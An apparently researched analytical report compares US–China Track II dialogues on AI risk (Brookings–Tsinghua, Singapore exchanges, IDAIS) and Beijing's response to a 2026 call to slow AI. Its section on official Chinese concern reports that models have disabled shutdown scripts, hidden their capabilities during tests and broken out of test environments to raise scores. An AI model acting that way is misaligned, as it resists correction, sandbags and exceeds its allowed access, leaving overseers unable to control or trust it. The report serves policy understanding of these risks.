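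Participants tell different stories of how the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began. At Brookings' webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (January 2025), Xiao Qian of CISS recalled that Brookings approached Fu after a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, recalled worrying in 2018 about an arms race between two governments that hardly spoke to each other about AI. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, mentioned a conversation with an unnamed senior leader about an arms race that could be "way more dangerous than nuclear".

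Forrest's Minderoo Foundation pays for much of the dialogue, so this convener also has a funder who fears AI, although Forrest's main concern is weapons that kill civilians. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names one other funder, the Berggruen Institute, which also co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Venice. Minderoo's money comes from a military ally of the United States, but Forrest's company sells most of its iron ore to China and would suffer badly if the two countries fought. Forrest also attends the dialogue, and gave closing remarks at the Munich round in February 2025 alongside one speaker from each host, according to CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025).

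According to Xiao and Zhu (2024) in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, Brookings and Tsinghua jointly decide on venues, topics, formats and participants, and they kept up two rounds a year even when relations between their governments were at their worst. Since the first round, the in-person meetings have taken place in third countries, with recent ones in Bali, Munich and Dubai. Brookings calls these countries neutral, which is questionable for Germany, a NATO member, but neither delegation has to travel to the other's capital.

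Both delegations are close to their governments. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists a Chinese team that includes two retired senior colonels, a director from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, and "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Colin Kahl, who has led the American delegation in recent years, was the Pentagon's head of policy under Biden. Xiao and Zhu write that the hosts invite official observers and send summary reports to government departments. The observers' presence brings the meetings close to Track 1.5, although the hosts call them Track II.

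### From autonomous weapons to loss of control

The first three rounds dealt with weapons. Participants discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack, how much human oversight they need, which data nobody should use or corrupt in training them, and what role the two countries should play in setting international rules. They kept the discussions confidential for more than a year, until Fu and Allen (2020) published *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. The teams agreed that such weapons must comply with the laws of war and remain under suitable human oversight. The Chinese side also proposed grading weapons by five levels of autonomy.

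Since then, the teams have used three methods to get past prepared positions. Early on, each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail, which Meserole thought were among the most useful things they did. If Americans believe that Chinese officers don't understand the technology's flaws, they will expect China to deploy it carelessly and will be tempted to cut corners themselves, and vice versa. The memos showed each team that the other knew about the flaws.

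The second method was scenarios. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. When the teams later met in person, Chinese and American participants played on the same side. The two delegations also took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that the differences between their proposals revealed what each feared most.

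The third was a glossary. By early 2023 CISS had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and the two had agreed on joint interpretations of 25. They still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. In the end each published its own glossary, with its own definitions. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself. Its definition of existential risk includes outcomes well short of extinction, such as permanent harm to a fifth of the world's population.

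A host has little opportunity to push its guests towards a conclusion when the two sides write parallel glossaries. A Chinese expert who finds the American definition of existential risk alarmist can write a different one, whereas a guest at an IDAIS meeting must eventually decide whether to sign the common text.

The dialogue also includes people who doubt some of the forecasts behind the AI-risk agenda. At the webinar in January 2025, moderator Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China center, said the Chinese team had been more skeptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Lu Chuanying, a Chinese member, said the current technical path would not lead to AGI. Dong Ting of CISS attributed the gap partly to philosophy and partly to Chinese investors, who want products that make money soon. Xiao added that Chinese scientists disagree fiercely with one another about AGI. One of the dialogue's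 hosts ran this public event, and its willingness to let participants contradict each other there makes it more credible when it reports that they agree.

The agenda has nevertheless moved closer to that of IDAIS. In February 2025 the teams discussed the terms "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk", and an employee of the AI company Anthropic chaired a session on ranking dangers. That November in Dubai they discussed loss of control and ran a scenario about non-state actors, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025). CISS (2026) reported that in February 2026 they discussed how to prevent loss of control by aligning AI systems, which means making them pursue the goals people intend.

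A dialogue with a different convener had attacks by non-state actors on its agenda two months before the IDAIS participants in London warned about them. This makes it less likely that SAIF chose the subject to suit its own purposes. The change is also visible in individual participants. Sun Chenghao, a member of the CISS team, complained in 2024 about scientists' "alarmist attitude" to existential risk, but in June 2026 listed loss of control over advanced systems among the problems that China and the United States share.

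### Mutual interest and mutual trust

R. David Edelman, a former White House official on the American team, says the dialogue rests on mutual interest because the two governments do not trust each other. Xiao similarly says it survived because both teams thought the subject was extremely important and that the two countries had to avoid a misunderstanding about it. Xiao also points to an encouraging precedent, the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognized nuclear powers published in 2022 after about ten years of difficult talks.

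The participants' relations are warmer than the phrase "mutual interest" suggests. Xiao said that the teams had built both understanding and trust among the experts. Meserole credited the privacy of the meetings, which relieved people of the pressure to perform, and the dinners where they got to know each other before the pandemic moved the meetings online. But Xiao also said that each new round of American sanctions made dialogue harder.

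All of these people helped run the dialogue they praised. Even if their account is accurate, it doesn't show that the Chinese team regards Brookings as impartial, because CISS has an equal say in the agenda and its experts may simply want to know how Americans think about autonomous weapons. Xiao has continued to co-host meetings with a Washington institute while criticizing the US government for viewing AI governance through "technological containment."

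### Officials' doubts about Track II

Hass, who worked on China policy in the Obama White House, has met skepticism about Track II both in government and since leaving it. Asked about this in Brookings' July 2026 podcast, Edelman conceded a good deal. People outside government are not the government, and a Track II dialogue can never claim to have more access than Track I. Edelman argued that it has other uses:

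- Unofficial experts can explore ideas that governments may then deny having anything to do with.
- Officials don't have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every problem, so they depend on outsiders who do.
- Outsiders may suggest directions that are more creative than those officials would come up with.

Edelman compared this with a United Nations expert group on cybersecurity, whose conclusions governments could adopt or ignore. The argument justifies Track II as a source of ideas, but it doesn't show officials whether the people across the table can influence their own government.

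Chinese participants face the question too. The CISS podcast episode *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust* (2026) has a segment called "Is Track II dialogue merely talking?" Even at Brookings, some people put official talks first. Kyle Chan, a fellow there, said in October 2026 that it matters to have a "green light from the top in China", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

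The dialogue's record of influence is respectable but hard to prove. Its members agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in November 2024. Kahl said the group was proud of this. But the United States had already made human control its own policy in 2022, so the dialogue could at most have helped bring China to the same position. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing should make shared AI risks a priority* also credits the talks with laying groundwork for the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Hass called that meeting "shambolic" because the governments arrived with different expectations, so any help Brookings and CISS gave in preparing it was not enough.

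Hass takes part in a dialogue full of former officials and has still encountered doubts about Track II, so an official who is unenthusiastic about IDAIS is not necessarily reacting to the cause it promotes.

### Singapore's scientific exchange

On April 26, 2025, Singapore's government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries for a one-day International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. The resulting research agenda, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), covers how to assess the risks of AI systems, build trustworthy ones, and monitor and control them once they are in use.

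About 15 of the people named in it, including Dong Ting from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, worked at Chinese institutions. These were Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI and Concordia AI. The American group was larger and more commercial, with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI as well as university researchers. The list includes no Chinese AI developer and no US federal official, although Britain, Japan, South Korea, France and the European Union sent people from their AI safety institutes or AI offices.

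The document leaves out AI policy, including proposals for governments to license models, delay releases or agree on treaties, all of which someone might suspect of favoring one country. It identifies certain research as an "area of mutual interest", where rivals lose little by sharing. It gives the example of the aircraft makers Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but exchange safety information.

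The narrow scope also makes agreement easier. A scientist who considers loss of control very unlikely can still agree that researchers should learn to measure the risk. The contributors took part as individuals, and the organizers describe the text as a synthesis of "points of broad consensus". Being listed as a contributor is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than signing an IDAIS statement.

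Singapore held a second exchange in May 2026, which led to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues' *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Chinese companies had joined by then, with employees of Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and RealAI contributing alongside employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Two people from the state institute CAICT also contributed. Huawei's presence is notable because the United States has restricted exports to the company since 2019.

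### How far AI-risk figures shaped the Singapore Consensus

People involved in IDAIS and the Future of Life Institute did much to shape the Singapore Consensus. An eight-member planning committee wrote the first draft in 2025. Three members, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, were founders of IDAIS, and a fourth, Xue Lan, had signed its statements from Beijing and Venice. A fifth, Max Tegmark, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group whose 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Tegmark was also one of five writing coordinators, two of whom worked for Singapore's government. The draft drew heavily on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs.

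The guest list shows the same influence. It includes Fynn Heide and Saad Siddiqui of SAIF, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, three people from the Future of Life Institute, and staff of other groups that study extreme risks or campaign about them. Some guests had different priorities. Rumman Chowdhury, for example, has worked mostly on harms that AI already causes, including bias. But few guests would have agreed that talk of losing control of AI is a distraction.

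In 2026 the advocates' role became more formal and easier to see. All four IDAIS founders sat on the 14-member steering committee, as did Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Tegmark, who was now listed under the Future of Life Institute instead of MIT. Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute also had staff among the writing coordinators and in the secretariat, where they worked beside Singaporean officials. Jaan Tallinn, one of SAIF's main donors, was a contributor. Guests who objected to the people behind IDAIS would have met many of them again in Singapore, even though the invitation carried a government's name.

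Their influence had limits. The organizers circulated the draft to every participant and revised it several times in response to comments. In the 2025 text, loss of control is one of seven topics under risk assessment. The 2026 executive summary lists three critical priorities and first mentions loss of control in the third, after misuse and freely downloadable models. A separate note that sorts the research by policy area covers it only after those two subjects and after child safety, mental health and AI agents in the economy. Campaigners against extinction would probably not have chosen that order on their own.

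Singapore also had its own purpose, which may have been to get its economy to use more AI. The 2025 text argues that safety research helps people "embrace AI with confidence" and leaves room for innovation, and its successor describes doubts about reliability as a barrier to adoption. This argument gives Chinese and American companies a commercial reason to take part, which a warning about human extinction does not.

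Most public comments about the host came from people involved. "The Singapore government was clever to say yes, there is an agreement," Tegmark told Euronews (2025), after complaining that the Paris AI summit had given the impression that people disagree about AI safety. He was praising Singapore for endorsing a conclusion, not for treating the countries fairly. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written from the hosts' side, describes Singapore as proud to have brought together "the best global minds". Neither remark shows how Chinese guests saw the host. Chinese companies' arrival in the second year is better evidence, since they didn't need to attend and had a year to read the first result.

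Singapore's position between the two powers probably helped. It trades heavily with China and lets American warships use its naval base, so both governments have reasons to stay on good terms with it. But Singapore did not write the agenda alone, and its influence over the text is hard to distinguish from that of the scientists it appointed.

### Comparing the conveners

| | Brookings–Tsinghua | Singapore exchange | IDAIS |
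|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | At least 14 since October 2019 | 2 since April 2025 | 5 since October 2023 |
| Subject | Military AI and escalation, later also loss of control | Technical safety research | Extreme risks and policies to reduce them |
| Officials | Invited observers, reports to government departments | Singaporean officials help run it, other governments send experts | Scientists brief officials after some meetings |
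| Published result | Parallel glossaries, essays | Research agenda | Signed statement |

The Brookings dialogue has the most regular contact with both governments. Chinese experts have taken part for seven years despite its American base, even with Kahl leading the delegation. Kahl served in the administration that imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, a closer connection to punitive measures than any SAIF has through its donors. The Chinese team may even value his background, because a former Pentagon official knows how people there think and can call those who still work there. CISS is similarly close to the Chinese state. In May 2026 it discussed cooperation with the United States on AI risks at a seminar that included experts from the Chinese military's National Defense University, according to CISS's *The 99th Security and Strategy Seminar* (2026).

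Others could see the same people as partial because of their closeness to government. A Chinese computer scientist with no interest in weapons may prefer meeting Bengio to meeting a former under secretary of defense. An American who distrusts Beijing may see a retired Chinese colonel as effectively a government official. Brookings and CISS manage this problem by giving each country its own host. That arrangement resembles the small, balanced teams of mediators that Menninga found effective in civil wars, but it does not make either host impartial.

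Public criticism of Brookings or Singapore as a convener is hard to find. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, covered the Brookings dialogue favorably in January 2025. But the early Brookings rounds were secret, so outsiders could not object to them, and Singapore's list of research priorities gives critics less to attack than a demand that governments restrain their companies. IDAIS publishes demands after every meeting, so any extra criticism it attracts may be a response to those demands rather than to its organizers.

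Other differences spoil the comparison. Brookings and CISS began their dialogue before ChatGPT drew mass attention to AI, and they have had years to build relationships that no convener could form in two meetings. Their participants are mostly security experts and former officials. IDAIS relies on eminent scientists, who are better placed to judge a technical claim but may know less about what their governments will accept. Singapore invited many working researchers and company employees. A Chinese institution might welcome one of these groups and avoid another for reasons unrelated to the convener.

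The dialogues also share too many people to count as independent tests. Fu Ying spoke at the Brookings–Tsinghua round in Munich in February 2025 and signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai that July. Xue Lan answered questions over dinner in Munich, helped plan the Singapore exchange in April and also signed the Shanghai statement. Both evidently consider an AI-risk organization an acceptable host, even though they had a well-established alternative. But Fu and Xue work at Tsinghua, as do Yao and Zhang, and people at a university with so many foreign partners may be more comfortable with Western conveners than people at most institutions in China.

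## Beijing's response to the September 2026 call to slow AI development

In an essay published on September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, asked the leading AI companies to slow down and the US government to hold China back. China's foreign ministry and state media attacked the essay within two days. Amodei shares the fear of losing control of AI that motivates SAIF and similar groups, though he doesn't convene dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists. He also openly wants an American advantage, so the Chinese reaction offers some evidence of whether Beijing objects more to that aim or to the fear of losing control.

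### A slowdown for everyone and chip controls for China

Amodei predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). He wanted the slowdown to become worldwide and acknowledged that this would require cooperation with China.

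Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would put the United States and the world in grave danger. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted action against distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. He expected such measures to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years.

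The two halves of the essay are consistent from an American point of view, because the further ahead American companies are, the longer they can slow down without a Chinese company overtaking them. But from China's point of view, Amodei was asking it to help with a slowdown while the United States kept restricting its access to chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on safety could look like under those conditions.

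The timing made suspicion more likely. A few days before the essay, three US security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation. Anthropic's plans for a record stock market listing had become public the day before the essay, and Xi Jinping was due to meet President Trump on September 24. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, two of Amodei's fiercest rivals, endorsed the call within a day or so. Their support could look like real alarm or like a cartel.

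### What each Chinese response attacked

In an editorial on Sunday, the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that only looked like a rational statement about safety, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The Global Times objected to technological barriers, "regulatory monopolies" and the exclusion of China from global AI governance. It didn't deny that people could lose control of AI, and warned that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control".

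The foreign ministry's reply on Monday was shorter and vaguer. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would damage global AI governance. "Fearmongering" could refer to fear of AI or fear of China. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) presents the remark as a response to both the calls for a slowdown and Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would threaten US security. A later Global Times article reports that the journalist had asked about Amodei's claim. "Confrontation" and "vicious competition" also fit the passages on China better. Guo called for open and inclusive development of AI, but in the published remarks he did not say whether AI is dangerous.

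The same day, the Global Times published a longer report, which People's Daily Online also ran as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Its reporters counted twelve mentions of China in the essay. They quoted Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications analyst, who found it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models.

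Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, came closer to attacking the warning itself. Liu argued that technology companies gain in the short term by portraying AI as more powerful and dangerous than it is, because a company that seems to control the future of civilization gets more attention from governments and a higher valuation. But Liu also said people should take the long-term risks seriously.

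Stan also counts the commerce ministry among the essay's critics. But the Associated Press links the ministry's complaints to the American accusations of distillation, so they may not show what the ministry thought of Amodei.

*US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), published by the Global Times on September 18, compared what the companies were asking for with what they were doing. Anthropic had committed to spending more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years, and OpenAI had released a new flagship model that month. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the leaders wanted to turn a temporary advantage into permanent barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that mandatory tests and outside audits would slow newcomers more than the companies already in front.

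Critics could also use Liu Dian's argument against IDAIS, although none of the analysts in the article mentioned it. IDAIS participants have called for independent audits and mandatory testing. Someone who thinks such rules exist to protect market leaders has no reason to favor them more when scientists propose them, even if the scientists have no commercial interest.

Sun Chenghao of CISS has argued more generally that calls for safety and calls for advantage have become hard to tell apart. This weakens a warning for the reason Kydd gave in the case of Haig and the Falklands. Amodei would like China to be cautious whether the danger is large or small, so Chinese officials learn little from hearing him say it is large.

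A warning is more believable if the person giving it has something to lose by it. The Global Times reporters were hostile, but they had a point when they said a company that believed in slowing down would do so itself. Still, Anthropic's failure to slow down doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere. Someone who honestly fears AI may also fear that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful developers.

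### Official Chinese concern about losing control

Chinese officials had been writing about loss of control over AI for two years before Amodei's essay. The main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee, TC260, prepares under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework, which isn't a law, describes risks and recommends measures. The first edition, in September 2024, said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The second edition, a year later, described a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*,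 took this as a sign of growing concern among China's technical experts and policy advisers.

The third edition of TC260's framework came out on September 14, 2026, the same day as the foreign ministry's reply, at the opening of a cybersecurity event in Jinan (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). It runs to about 130 pages in Chinese and English, so it can't have been written in response to Amodei. In its preface, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether its development outruns their ability to predict and control it.

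As examples, the committee reports that some models have altered or disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, while others have detected that they were being tested and concealed their capabilities. It also reports that some broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. In Shanghai in 2025, IDAIS participants had expressed the same worry about deceptive systems. Chinese regulators may have reached it independently, since they could have learned of such incidents from the technical news.

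The same framework also mixes safety with national advantage, as Sun says Americans do, and an American reader could find some passages self-serving. It lists export controls by "individual countries" among the safety risks, because a country that loses its supply of chips and software can't rely on its AI systems. It also makes innovation and development the first priority of AI governance. So the regulator behind the framework can believe that people might lose control of AI and still reject a slowdown.

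Xi Jinping has used similar language in public. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said AI should "always remain under human control" and, by Xiao's account, devoted one of the four main parts of his speech to safety. "Human control" can mean many things, from a soldier approving a drone strike to an engineer being able to switch off a model. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes a more specific passage, in which Xi called for constant improvement of measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI is an American group that campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, and it was looking for encouraging statements, so its selection is weak evidence of how often Chinese leaders raise the subject. Xi's words still matter because Chinese officials take their cues from them.

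Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote an essay that journalists also cite as evidence of Chinese concern. It appeared on September 13 in the internet regulator's magazine. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, set it beside Beijing's rejection of the slowdown. However, the six dangers that Chen lists are mostly different from the ones Amodei fears. A long extract appears in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), whose title means "China's minister of state security: AI development brings six major risks and challenges":

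1. Hostile forces could use fake videos and automated accounts to undermine the political system.
2. AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier. Chen names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples.
3. Foreign spies could collect sensitive data, including what Chinese users type into foreign AI products.
4. Certain countries use trade blacklists, technology controls and closed systems to keep others behind.
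5. Opaque algorithms and automated decisions could disrupt public order and leave nobody clearly responsible.
6. AI is changing warfare.

None of the six risks is loss of control, meaning a system that people can't correct or shut down, although the fifth touches on a lack of oversight. Most are about what enemies and rivals do with AI. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen's first concern is political and ideological security, and notes that he didn't accuse anyone of using the American models against China. Chen agrees with Amodei that AI is dangerous, but he counts Anthropic's product among the dangers, which an American who read only headlines about the essay might miss.

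Chen's ministry does pay some attention to AI systems that act on their own. On September 17 it publicized details of AI "hijacking" websites and secretly building an "underground forum", according to the headline of a China News Service report. In May, the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk and leave final decisions to users.

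Beijing also issued a milder official statement in the same month as the foreign ministry's sharp reply. It said that no country or company could deal with AI's risks alone and supported a framework led by the United Nations, according to Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework* (2026). ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI.

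### What Chinese readers saw of earlier Western warnings

Chinese coverage of Amodei had been much friendlier in January 2026, when he published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the dangers of advanced AI that also presented the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The next day AI Era, a technology account with millions of followers on WeChat, summarized the essay respectfully and called Amodei "gentle and elegant".

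Calvin Duff found this example while studying Chinese reactions to Western writing on AI safety during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. AI Frontiers published the results in May 2026 as *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*. Duff collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four essays. The sources included news articles, WeChat posts and discussions on the question-and-answer site Zhihu. All four essays predict AI far beyond human ability within a few years and treat competition between the United States and China as a central theme.

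| Essay | What it argues or describes | Chinese sources | Share mentioning US–China competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" (Leopold Aschenbrenner) | The US should keep its dominance with an AI version of the Manhattan Project | 13 | Not reported separately |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang) | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Not reported separately |
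| "AI 2027" (Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues) | A race between the US and China to superintelligence | More than 20 | 60% |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" (Dario Amodei) | The main risks of powerful AI and how to defend against them | More than 20 | 18% |

Duff classed 85 percent of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on what the essay said. Only 43 percent mentioned US–China competition, most of them in passing. By subtraction, about half of the sources on the first two essays must have mentioned it. The sources omitted Amodei's China passages most often, although he is among the most vocal advocates of American chip controls on China.

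Editors removed or obscured references to China and the Communist Party. One summary discussed the misuse of AI to seize power but left out Amodei's point that the Chinese government might do it. A recruitment company's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". AI Era cut everything about China from the "AI 2027" timeline. Wall Street News, a large Chinese financial outlet, published almost all of Amodei's essay but omitted the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party.

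Duff thinks individual writers and editors probably made these cuts themselves. The original essays are freely accessible in China, and some sources discussed the China passages openly, so a government order seems unlikely. The same gaps would appear whether editors wanted to avoid trouble or thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics.

The study is good evidence that many technically minded Chinese readers have come across Western arguments about losing control of AI. Most sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and Duff estimates that the two most popular essays each had more than a million readers in total. Some readers felt personally at risk. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in the back of a car whose front is already over a cliff.

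It is weaker evidence that those readers agree. Summarizing an argument neutrally doesn't mean accepting it, so Duff's description of the coverage as "sympathetic" goes beyond what the 85 percent figure shows. People who comment on a long thread about "AI 2027" are unusually interested in the subject. Few of the sources were close to the state. The state-owned news site The Paper covered two of the essays and a state-backed think tank discussed a third, which isn't enough to show what officials thought.

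The omissions also make it hard to tell whether Chinese readers tolerate a Western author's hostility toward their government, which would matter most to a convener. Someone who read Amodei's January essay without the passage on the Communist Party could not object to that passage, so the calm reception can't show such tolerance. A better test would compare the sources that mentioned US–China competition with those that didn't. Duff doesn't publish that comparison, but about 26 of the 61 sources mentioned competition and about nine of the 61 weren't neutral. Even if all nine were among the 26, about 17 of the 26, or roughly two-thirds, stayed neutral. A passing reference to rivalry evidently didn't provoke most writers, though a full account of Amodei's views on the Party might have.

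Oliver Guest, who wrote the guide for dialogue organizers with Fynn Heide, suggested and supervised Duff's study. Duff concludes that unofficial dialogues can skip the basic explanations of AI risk and move sooner to policy, since technically literate guests will already know them. That is probably right about the technical arguments, but a Chinese guest who knows Amodei only from an edited translation may have too favorable an idea of what some Western safety advocates want.

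### Is containment the real objection?

In January, Chinese outlets left out Amodei's views on China and treated his warnings with respect. In September, state media led with his views on China and condemned him. This change fits well with the view that Beijing objects to containment and not to warnings about losing control, but other things had changed too. Commercial technology writers wrote most of the coverage in January, while the September response came from state media and diplomats, days before a summit. By then, Amodei had also called for a slowdown.

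The angry replies alone are weak evidence of Beijing's view on loss of control. Beijing would have attacked the chip controls if it disliked only those, and probably also if it thought the talk of lost control was nonsense, because containment is the easier target and attacking it wins more sympathy at home and in developing countries. The governance framework is better evidence because it was written for Chinese developers and regulators, so there was no need to please Americans. Three successive editions have included loss of control, in increasing detail.

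In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI (which the article calls Concordia University) sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. He points out that the new framework covers autonomous agents, cyber threats and self-improving AI. Concordia's work depends on such common ground, but anyone can check his claim against the framework.

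The conclusion does not hold if the warning includes the call for a slowdown, because Beijing might well have refused to slow down even if Amodei had opposed chip controls. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told The Guardian that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies because it regards AI as essential to its sovereignty. China's latest five-year plan relies on spreading AI through the economy. The Global Times article of September 18 attacked the slowdown itself, and the framework puts development first.

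Beijing accepts in its own documents that people could lose control of AI, but it rejects containment and has shown no wish for a slowdown led by American companies. Nobody has tested whether it would accept a slowdown that treated both countries alike, because Amodei's proposal came with chip controls. President Trump also dismissed the slowdown, so Beijing had little reason to say what it would accept.

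These differences matter to conveners. A joint warning about AI that deceives people adds little to what Chinese regulators have already said. The Venice plan for safety cases and the London call for delaying the release of dangerous models go further. These rules would slow particular models in both countries, but a Chinese official who had just read the Global Times might not distinguish them from the September call to slow AI development.

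### How suspicion could spread to the dialogues

Company staff who take part in the dialogues are one possible channel. Anthropic staff have signed IDAIS statements, and an Anthropic employee chaired a session of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue in 2025. A Chinese guest might reasonably wonder whether such a person speaks as a scientist or for an employer that wants stricter controls on China. Testifying for Anthropic to a US Senate committee in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) said it was the only leading AI company to refuse service to Chinese-owned businesses anywhere in the world. A ByteDance researcher at a safety dialogue could therefore meet someone whose employer won't accept ByteDance as a customer.

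Distrust of Anthropic extends to Chinese engineers who already believe AI will be powerful. On September 13, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, published a widely shared personal blog post. Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu expects AI to match his specialist programming work within a year and feels unable to stop, since other companies would carry on without him. He trusts neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to share the most advanced AI, and Anthropic is the company he least wants to control it.

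Liu might welcome a dialogue on safety, because he describes the kind of race that such meetings are supposed to help people escape. He would be less likely to trust an invitation from Anthropic. He objects to a few companies holding all the power, which is a separate concern from national bias or doubt about the danger. A convener could treat China fairly and still lose his trust if it seemed close to those companies. SAIF's refusal of money from corporate AI laboratories helps in this respect, but Tallinn's investment in Anthropic does not.

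An organization's ideas can also raise suspicion. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from ChinAI, an English-language newsletter on Chinese AI, examines how Anthropic's case for chip controls depends on AI becoming decisive very soon. Controls may delay China by some years, but they also push it to develop its own chips. The delay matters most if AI's great effects are only a few years away. If they are more than a decade away, China has time to build an independent chip industry, and the controls may backfire. So anyone who persuades Washington that superhuman AI is close also strengthens the argument for chip controls, whether or not they mean to.

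AI-risk organizations usually argue that there is little time. A Chinese critic could therefore accuse a convener of helping to contain China just by giving that warning, without finding any link to Anthropic or the US government. The accusation would be unfair to a group that opposes export controls, and the IDAIS statements don't call for them. But to answer it, a convener would have to say what it thinks of the controls, since treating its guests well wouldn't easily settle the matter. Taking a position would risk offending either its Chinese guests or people in Washington.

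The best evidence that the suspicion hasn't spread comes from Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who criticized Amodei in the Global Times. Ten days earlier, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao named IDAIS and the growing number of Track II dialogues as places where experts were already discussing technical problems that the two governments should take up. Xiao blamed politics for most of the remaining obstacles and didn't complain about the conveners. Xiao also criticized American sanctions and export controls in the article, so the praise for IDAIS came from someone alert to American attempts to contain China.

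Xiao helps run the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and has an interest in defending unofficial meetings. The article also appeared before Amodei's essay, so it can't show whether anyone's opinion of IDAIS changed afterwards. But Xiao had known for years that Anthropic supported chip controls and evidently didn't hold this against a dialogue whose statements Anthropic employees had signed.

Chinese institutions may be more cautious than Xiao, who wrote that Chinese and American researchers had fewer opportunities to meet and should be able to do so without fearing for their reputations or future travel. A university administrator who approves foreign trips may know nothing about who funds SAIF, but will have seen the state press describe an American's safety proposal as Cold War strategy. The administrator's safest choice is to refuse permission, or to allow the trip and ask the scientist not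 to sign anything. The fifth IDAIS meeting took place in April 2026, five months before the essay, so its guest list can't show whether this is happening, and Chinese scientists' responses to the next invitations will be better evidence.

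## The Sanders panel of April 2026 and American suspicion of dialogue with China

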